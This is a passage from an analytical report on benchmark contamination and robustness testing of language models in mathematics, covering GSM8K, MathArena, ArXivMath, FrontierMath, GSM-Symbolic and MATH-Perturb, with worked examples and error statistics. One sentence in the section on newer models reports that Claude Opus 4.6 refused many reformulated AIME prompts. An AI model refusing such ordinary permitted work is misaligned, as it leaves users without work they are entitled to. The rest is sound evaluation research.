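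Some models don't fit the explanation. Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest score of any model and its chatbot version had the highest, yet their drops were similar. The Llemma models had high scores and almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B, had one of the largest drops but a fairly low score. Its developers had trained it with rewards for individual steps of a solution. This training may have taught it the reasoning for GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves.

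Leaked copies are therefore probably only part of the cause. Developers may also have collected training problems that resemble GSM8K, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it. Both practices would raise scores on GSM8K more than on new problems, and a search for leaked text would not detect either one.

### Splitting an exam by date

Researchers can avoid writing questions if an exam changes every year. In 2023, a Microsoft team did this with the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *AGIEval*, separated the 2022 questions and compared GPT-4's score on them with its score on the full set. The full set includes the 2022 questions, which hides some of the difference. Subtracting them gives these scores:

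| Subject | Older questions | 2022 questions | Number from 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Geography | 77.8% | 73.0% | 37 |
| Biology | 75.0% | 77.6% | 58 |
| Chemistry | 55.9% | 42.2% | 64 |
| Physics | 39.0% | 40.0% | 5 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 49.7% | 29.8% | 47 |
| Mathematics, fill in the answer | 19.4% | 4.0% | 25 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the drop was minor outside mathematics. In mathematics it was large, with GPT-4 getting 14 of the 47 new multiple-choice questions right when its rate on older questions would have given about 23. It got only one of the 25 fill-in questions right, compared with an expected five.

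Contamination could explain this, but the 2022 papers may also have been harder. Nobody matched them to the older papers for difficulty, as the GSM1k team did with its problems. The physics result, two right answers out of five, covers too few questions to support either explanation.

In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi et al. (2025) later applied the same idea to Art of Problem Solving, a forum where people discuss contest mathematics. They found that models scored significantly lower on more recent problems, and suggest that exposure during pretraining may explain the higher scores on older ones. Here too, a change in the difficulty of the forum's problems could contribute.

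### Scoring contests as soon as they end

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on mathematics contest problems within hours or days of the problems' release. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) argue in *MathArena* that this leaves developers too little time to train on them. Contest organizers also try to avoid problems that have appeared before.

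Each model answers every question four times, and its score is the average. A program extracts the final answers and compares them with the official ones. A language model checks the program's decisions, and people examine any disagreement. The public leaderboard marks every model that came out after the contest, since its developer could have trained on the questions.

The project's best-known test is the AIME, an American school contest with 30 questions a year, each answered with a whole number from 0 to 999. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests and used human results to adjust for difficulty. If the top tenth of contestants scored higher in 2024 than in 2025, for example, a model should score higher in 2024 too. Most models scored 10 to 20 percent higher on the 2024 contest than this method predicted, and an early Alibaba model, QwQ-32B-Preview,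 scored nearly 60 percent higher.

On HMMT, a less prominent contest run by Harvard and MIT students, the differences were much smaller. This makes contamination a more plausible explanation for the AIME results, since questions from a famous contest are more likely to be in the training data. AIME 2024 was also one of the contests whose questions Qwen2.5 could reproduce in the completion test.

The first reactions to AIME 2025 were more reassuring. In *ai did well on the 2025 aime*, the blogger lemmata (2025) observed that the top models did about as well as they had on the 2024 exam. The comparison covered only those models and the first 15 questions, half of the contest. Top models have the least to gain from leaked answers, so both findings could be right.

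### A new contest can contain old questions

A new exam can contain questions similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with OpenAI's Deep Research tool and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions. Six were on Stack Exchange's mathematics site, one was on Quora and one was on Wyzant, a tutoring site that publishes answers to students' questions. They found a match for only one HMMT question.

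The Quora match is very close. The first AIME question asked for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". In base b, those numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and the Quora page asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. The solution is short:

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

So b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is greater than 9, it can only be 21 or 49, and the answer is their sum, 70. A model that had learned a solution from Quora would only need to add the two numbers.

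The Wyzant match is looser. Both problems concern a symmetrical trapezoid with a circle inside that touches all four sides, but the Wyzant problem gives an area of 510 and a radius of 10, while the AIME problem gives an area of 72 and a radius of 3. Memorizing the method from Wyzant could help a model a lot on the AIME problem, even though the Wyzant answer would be wrong there.

Balunovic and colleagues list the addresses of these pages but don't report whether each had a correct answer. They say that most of the eight questions were easy and that the matches don't affect the overall results.

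That judgment is fair for strong models. At its highest setting, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly answered an average of 26 of the contest's 30 questions (86.7 percent). Even if it got all eight matched questions right purely by recall, it still solved an average of 18 of the other 22, or 82 percent.

A very small model could have earned its whole score on questions with close matches online. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, got six questions right, or 20 percent, and eight questions had close matches. There is no evidence that its six were among those eight, but the total score doesn't rule it out.

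### How much can 30 questions tell us?

Small tests leave a lot to luck. If a model gets a proportion p of N independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

The standard error of a score of 80 percent on 30 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073, or about 7 points. A model with a true ability of 80 percent could therefore score from about 66 to 94 percent, depending on which questions the organizers chose.

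| Number of questions | Standard error at 80% | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 (one AIME) | 7.3 points | ±14 points |
| 130 (four MathArena contests from 2025) | 3.5 points | ±7 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points | ±4 points |
| 1,205 (GSM1k) | 1.2 points | ±2 points |

MathArena's published ranges for a single contest are half as wide as this. It gives plus or minus 7 points for a model that scored 80.8 percent on AIME 2025. Balunovic and colleagues use the same formula and define N as the number of questions, which is 30. But their ranges match an N of 120, which counts four answers to each question.

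Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on each answer, but they don't add new questions. Suppose a model always solves the same 24 problems and always fails the other six. Its 120 answers contain no more information about next year's contest than 30 would. The narrower range is reasonable for predicting the model's score on the same contest, but too narrow for judging how well it solves AIME problems in general.

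Comparing two years is harder still, because if each year's score has a standard error of about 7 points, the difference has a standard error of about 10. A single model's scores could therefore differ by 20 points through luck alone. Testing dozens of models doesn't solve this, because they are all tested on the same 30 questions. If the 2025 questions happened to be harder for language models, nearly every model's score would drop. The adjustment for human scores helps only if the same questions are hard for people and for models.

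Comparisons between models on the same contest are more reliable, since neither model gets an easier set. Even so, MathArena could only place GPT-5, the top scorer on AIME 2025, between first and ninth. Reducing the standard error to 2 points at 80 percent accuracy would take 400 questions, or more than 13 years of AIME contests.

### Replacing contests with research papers

School contests no longer tell the best models apart. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, lists MathArena's published results as of September 18, 2026, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 100 percent on AIME 2026. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain that MathArena has retired its contests because the best models had nearly perfect scores and contamination was a concern. They think the contests are still useful mainly for testing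 smaller models and new training methods.

MathArena now takes its questions from new mathematics papers. For its ArXivMath benchmark, a language model reads the abstracts of papers recently posted online and rejects about 95 percent of the papers. It then reads the rest in full and writes one question from each, with a single answer that the paper establishes. After a second automated check, a person reviews every question. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem.

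The models can run calculations but have no internet access, so they can't look up the paper. A new edition normally appears each month, and MathArena retires it after three months. The latest scores are:

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
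| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open model) | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 (open model) | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

Four of the five models scored lower in October than in August, so the October questions may have been harder. With only about 50 questions a month, most of the changes could also be due to chance. Kimi's 19-point fall is close to the limit of what chance would explain.

Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always score about the same on editions from before and after the models' release. The later editions contain questions the models cannot have seen, so this suggests that contamination has had little effect on these scores.

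An OpenAI model writes the ArXivMath questions and an OpenAI model has the best score, so the benchmark may favor OpenAI's models. But across 28 models, ArXivMath scores correlate at 0.95 with scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath, whose questions come from human experts. That makes a large bias unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a small advantage for OpenAI's models.

Models can also guess final answers. MathArena therefore has a second benchmark, ArXivLean, on which models must write a complete proof that the program Lean can check. Remembering or guessing a number earns no credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 47.2 percent, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 35.8 percent.

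MathArena estimates an overall score across its active benchmarks of 80.6 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17.6 percent for o4-mini, the best model in May 2025. Leaked homework answers can't explain a rise like that on questions taken from newly published papers.

### FrontierMath and problems without a known answer

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and keeps private and off the web. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the model also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved.

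Private questions can't leak through Chegg or Stack Exchange, but models may still have seen them. Balunovic and colleagues object that FrontierMath's creators have given selected organizations access to it, and they cite Epoch's own statement about OpenAI. Outsiders also can't inspect the questions, so scores are harder to check than those on a public contest.

Open problems have no known answers that could leak into training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) reports that the model solved five in one day.

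Such a model still draws on its training data, some of which may be homework solutions. It may combine a known theorem with a technique from another field, as a mathematician would. But if the result is new, the model can't be recalling the answer, and combining known methods to prove it is problem solving by any ordinary definition.

A list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate, because people seldom hear about the failed attempts. Epoch's newest benchmark deals with this by fixing the list in advance. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has a fixed budget to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Every problem it fails to solve counts against it, and no answer key exists to contaminate its training data.

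### Why this doesn't validate older scores

The new proofs and the scores on new papers show that the strongest systems can do more than repeat answers they have seen. These results don't show how much of any particular benchmark score came from memory, because a model that can prove a new theorem may still answer an MMLU question by recalling a flashcard.

The GSM8K score of Yi-6B-Chat, a 2024 model, overstated how well it would do on similar new problems by about 8 points. Results from GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, don't make that earlier score any more accurate. A chart of progress that begins with inflated scores for early models will make the improvement since then look smaller than it was.

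A high score in one area also doesn't reliably predict a high score in another. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering index. Scores can differ much more between kinds of mathematics. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored perfectly on AIME 2026, but in *TCSAlgBench* they proved only 18.1 and 4.5 percent of the problems over five runs.

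Small models need to be tested separately, even when they come from the same developer as a strong one. Mistral Large did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, but smaller Mistral models did worse on the new problems in GSM1k. Testing only Mistral Large could have led someone to conclude that the whole family's GSM8K scores were sound.

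## Do models still succeed when a familiar question is changed?

Strong models usually succeed when a school mathematics question gets new names or numbers. They do worse when a small change makes the usual method fail, or when a competition problem moves to a new setting. Some of that drop probably comes from models relying on familiar solutions, but some comes from the changed questions being harder.

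An altered-question test changes the numbers, wording or conditions of known questions. It can give better clues about why a model fails than a test with new questions. The studies below alter benchmark questions and programming exercises, and none takes its questions from homework-answer sites.

### Four ways to change the pipe question

| Change | New version | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
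| Wording | Two taps run into an empty pool; alone, one needs 6 hours and the other 3 | 2 hours | Whether success depends on the original text |
| Numbers | The pipes take 6 and 4 hours | 2.4 hours | Whether the model can repeat the method |
| Irrelevant detail | The original, plus "The second pipe is 5 years old" | 2 hours | Whether the model uses only the facts that matter |
| Condition | One pipe fills the tank in 6 hours and the other drains it in 3 | It never fills | Whether the model notices that the usual method fails |

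If one pipe fills the tank in 6 hours and the other in 4, together they fill 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 of the tank per hour, so they need 12/5 = 2.4 hours. A model that memorized "2 hours" would get this version wrong but the first and third right.

In the last version, the drain can remove water twice as fast as the first pipe adds it, so an empty tank stays empty. An answer of "2 hours" suggests that the model added the two rates, as the familiar template requires. If the model answers "6 hours", it may have subtracted the rates but ignored the minus sign, which gives the time a full tank takes to empty.

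Even an answer of "2 hours" doesn't prove that the model recalled a template. Tanks in textbooks nearly always fill, so a model might treat "drains" as a mistake and answer the more usual question.

### New names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known test of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers. Each template has conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring one number to be divisible by another. The team generated 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in all, and reviewed ten per template by hand.

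They tested 25 models, which saw eight solved examples before each question. A second set, GSM-NoOp, also added a detail that should not affect the answer. These are some of the results:

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0% | 74.0% | 20.4% |
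| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of contamination, but they also hypothesized more broadly that models cannot reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". GPT-4o's nearly identical scores on the original and renumbered questions fit poorly with that hypothesis. The much larger drops in the last column are better evidence for it, if the added details really were irrelevant.

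### How much of the drop was luck or harder arithmetic?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) criticize the statistics behind the GSM-Symbolic claims. The original significance test treated each model's score on the 100 questions as exact. But a score of 87 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points, so Gemma's 8-point drop is only just larger than luck would easily explain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that even the usual error bars tend to be too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

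Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They think someone who understands a school problem should solve every version of it, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. That is a reasonable standard for perfect reasoning, but a model can fall short of it through careless mistakes, without having memorized anything.

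Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their analysis allows for some templates being harder than others:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × variant + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, "variant" is 1 for a changed question and 0 for an original, and u is a separate adjustment for each template. If b is clearly below zero, the changes made the questions harder for that model. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant effect, and about one would be expected to by chance.

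The rerun also casts doubt on the largest drop in the original results. Mirzadeh and colleagues list Gemma-7b as falling from 50.0 to 25.6 percent, but they give the same 25.6 percent, with the same spread, for its chat version. One entry is probably a copying error, since Długosz and colleagues found no significant change for Gemma-7b.

The changed questions also contain larger numbers, so Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The pipe question with 6 and 3 hours has a load of 0.78 + 0.48 = 1.26. With 60 and 30 hours, it is solved the same way but has a load of 3.26. After they added this load to the equation, the effect of changing the questions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

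Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was not the main problem. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9 percent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new versions. At those rates, if a solution needs four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting all four right falls from 95.7 to 93.4 percent. Arithmetic could therefore explain only about 2 of Gemma's 8 lost points.

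The causes also seem to differ between models. When Phi-2 wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, its drop disappeared. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation other than patterns learned in training. But the drop in these two models occurred only with the original prompt, so they can't rule out sensitivity to the prompt's format.

### Five small kiwis

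In GSM-NoOp's best-known question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues think models turn such remarks into calculations because similar remarks in the training data called for them. Some models hardly improved when shown eight solved versions of the same question without the extra detail, but others improved a lot.

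A more charitable explanation is that details in school problems nearly always matter, so a solver may suspect that the small kiwis are mentioned for a reason. But that doesn't excuse every mistake. In another question, the task is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given today's prices and the fact that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10 percent off and answered $261.90.

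*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) retries Apple's GSM-NoOp test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant details for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged which details were truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On the full set, the drop in accuracy was close to what Apple originally found. On the 117 questions that passed, accuracy dropped by 0 to 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

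This is good evidence that newer models can ignore plainly irrelevant facts. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity caused the whole original drop, because the filter also removed some details that most people would ignore, such as "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which resembles the old prices in Liam's question. A second judge kept 36 percent of the details instead of 12 percent, and the drops were again indistinguishable from zero. That helps, but both judges were language models, and people would need to mark the details to establish how many were really ambiguous.

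### When the usual method fails

Most changes in GSM-Symbolic leave the solution method intact. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with two new versions of each of 279 difficult MATH problems. The simple version has a different answer but can be solved by the same method. The hard version also looks much like the original, but the old method no longer works.

Twelve doctoral students wrote the problems, and a second person checked each answer. The team then rechecked every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the official one, which should have caught many faulty questions.

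| Model | Original | Same method | New method needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The last column does not reliably measure memorization, because the team deliberately made those problems harder. *RIDE* (2025) also made competition problems harder, so its results have the same limitation. It reports an average relative drop of 21.7 percent, and even GPT-5 scored lower.

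In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in a row is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and each presenter must sit next to the one before. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 repeated attempts, it got the problem right half the time.

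After inspecting 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that misapplying a method in this way caused 40 percent of o1-mini's failures and 25 percent of Claude's. They counted only failures on problems whose easier version the model had solved. Both percentages are very rough because they come from so few errors.

Researchers also gave models the original problem and its solution first, as a student might look up a similar question on Chegg. This usually helped when the changed problem could be solved with the same method. On the hard versions, it corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong, so most models gained less than 5 points overall.

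The best evidence of recall in MATH-Perturb comes from comparing problems in MATH's official training set, which developers are free to train on, with problems from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3 percent of the original training problems but only 5.2 percent of the original test problems. On the simple versions, which change a problem's details but not the method for solving it, the model solved 7.3 percent of the training problems and 7.8 percent of the test problems. Harder arithmetic alone can't easily explain why its 27-point advantage on the training problems disappeared. By contrast, o1-mini did about equally well on both groups, before and after the changes.

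### Putnam problems in a new setting

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, used 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult contest for North American university students. They made four versions of each problem by renaming its variables. One version uses helpful names such as "radius", and another uses meaningless strings such as "qzxwvtnp". A fifth version changes the mathematical setting and the answer but is meant to preserve the plan of the proof. In a 1938 problem about a buoy, for example, it replaces two cones with one. The solver can follow the same five steps, but the best ratio of height to radius changes from about 0.89 to 1.55.

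All 18 models in the main study did worse in the new settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.4 percent on the original questions, 72.9 percent with meaningless names and 63.5 percent in new settings. OpenAI's o3 scored 51.5, 46.8 and 38.6 percent on the same three versions. Hao and colleagues conclude that current models are weakest at carrying a plan into a changed setting.

The researchers' own check on difficulty weakens that conclusion. They asked a language model to compare each original problem with its new version, without telling it which was which. It rated 487 of the new versions harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537, average accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5 to 18.1 percent. Renaming lowered average accuracy on the same problems by at most 2.0 points. The new setting may still have a small effect, but much of the headline drop seems to come from harder problems.

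A paired comparison can show more than two averages. It follows each question and counts how often the model's answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, Hao and colleagues had 76 usable pairs. The new setting turned 24 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones:

drop = (24 − 6) / 76 = 23.7 percentage points

If the change made no difference, the 30 switches should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by luck only about once in 700 tests. Pairing removes the risk that one set covers easier topics, but the changed version of each problem could still be harder.

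Researchers also have to allow for answers that change by chance. Across the 18 models, even with the helpful names, models failed 30 percent of the problems they had previously solved. Yet no model's overall score changed by more than 3.5 points, so nearly as many failures must have become successes. Most of these changes probably have little to do with the new names. Each model answered each version only once, so it might have changed many of its answers if asked the original questions again.

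### Changing the answer options

Quiz and flashcard pages often contain multiple-choice questions, so a model may have memorized which option was correct. Shuffling the options can expose a model that has memorized only the correct answer's letter, but not one that has memorized its text, such as "2 hours".

*None of the Others* (2025) proposes replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". Suppose the pipe question originally offered 2, 3, 4.5 and 9 hours. Once the correct answer, "2 hours", is replaced, a model that only associates it with the question can no longer pick it. The paper argues that the model must now reject the other options by reasoning.

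That argument is a little too strong. A model that has memorized "2 hours" could choose "None of the other answers" because "2 hours" is missing. The change can also lower a capable model's score, because this option is usually wrong in ordinary tests. In subjects such as law or history, the official answer may be only the best of four, so a reasonable solver might pick the next best once it is removed.

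An earlier test instead removes the useful information from the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes giving a model the question with the correct answer repeated for all four options and asking for the letter. In the pipe example, A to D would all be "2 hours", so only memory of the original letter could help. Another version leaves the options blank.

The study found that memorized letters could not explain why models can often beat guessing when they see only the options. Models may instead pick up clues in the options, for example if correct ones tend to be longer. Rewriting the options can remove such clues, so a lower score afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that the model had seen the question before.

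### How far have newer models closed the gap?

The best models already score near the maximum on the original questions. Gemini 3 Pro leads Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) with 96.4 percent, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on it. The published notes for MATH-Perturb's leaderboard list DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025, so Huang and colleagues offer little evidence about later progress on problems that need a new method.

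When the wording of a question was changed, the leading models of early 2026 did well even on some very strange text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered AIME questions in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing them in a zigzag, and explained each rule in the prompt. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled the changes. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, which lowered its score but is little evidence of how well it does mathematics. Some open models lost more than half their accuracy on average.

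However, this test can't rule out memorized answers. Once a model has unscrambled the text, it has the original AIME question, and the original answer is still correct.

Typing errors can also lower a model's accuracy. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard mistakes lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy in thinking mode by 14.7 points, and GSM8K was the most affected task. The mistakes might have stopped the model from recognizing a familiar question, but they might also have destroyed information that any solver needs.

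Changing a computer program's inputs is closer to changing the times in the pipe question. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what short programs would output. GPT-5.2 got 99.1 percent right with the original inputs, but its score fell by 19.5 percentage points when the inputs were changed. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the changed inputs, so they can't have been much harder for every model. Memorized outputs could explain GPT-5.2's drop, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

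In 2024, GPT-4o already did almost equally well on school problems when their numbers were changed, and strong models now have little trouble with plainly irrelevant details. Results vary much more on harder tasks. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra.

### Separating recall from a harder question

Repeated attempts help to separate a real weakness from luck. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) considers only questions that a model always gets right in their original form. It then measures the largest drop across several kinds of change, including new wording, distractions and an added contradiction that leaves no solution:

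largest drop = max(accuracy on original − accuracy on changed version)

The method labels a model's success "robust" if its largest drop in accuracy is 10 points or less, and "spurious" if the drop is 25 points or more. Suppose a model always solves the original pipe question and solves a reworded version 95 percent of the time. When the question is changed so that the tank drains and never fills, the model answers correctly only 60 percent of the time. Its largest drop is 40 points, so its success is labeled spurious. This label can be unfair, because a single faulty or confusing change is enough to produce it.

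Answer keys need checking for the same reason. If the key is wrong on 5 percent of the changed questions, a solver that answers every question correctly will score only 95 percent.

Human scores on both versions would help with difficulty. One group could answer the original pipe question and another the changed version, so that nobody learns from seeing both. Researchers could then compare the two drops:

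extra drop = model's drop − people's drop

If a model's score falls from 90 to 75 percent when questions are changed, and people's scores fall from 80 to 70, the model drops 5 points more than people do. Mirzadeh and colleagues assert that the scores of a student who understood the mathematics would not vary as much as the models' did, but they give no human scores. Zhang and colleagues timed people on GSM8K and its newly written counterpart, so comparing models with people in this way is practical.

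People are an imperfect control because they learn templates too. A student who has practised many pipe problems may answer "2 hours" before noticing the drain. A better check for contamination would be to make the same changes to questions that a model has seen and to equally difficult questions that it hasn't. If its score falls equally on both, memory of the original questions is unlikely to be the cause of the drop. The comparison of MATH's training and test problems comes close to this, but such a comparison requires knowing which questions were in the training data.
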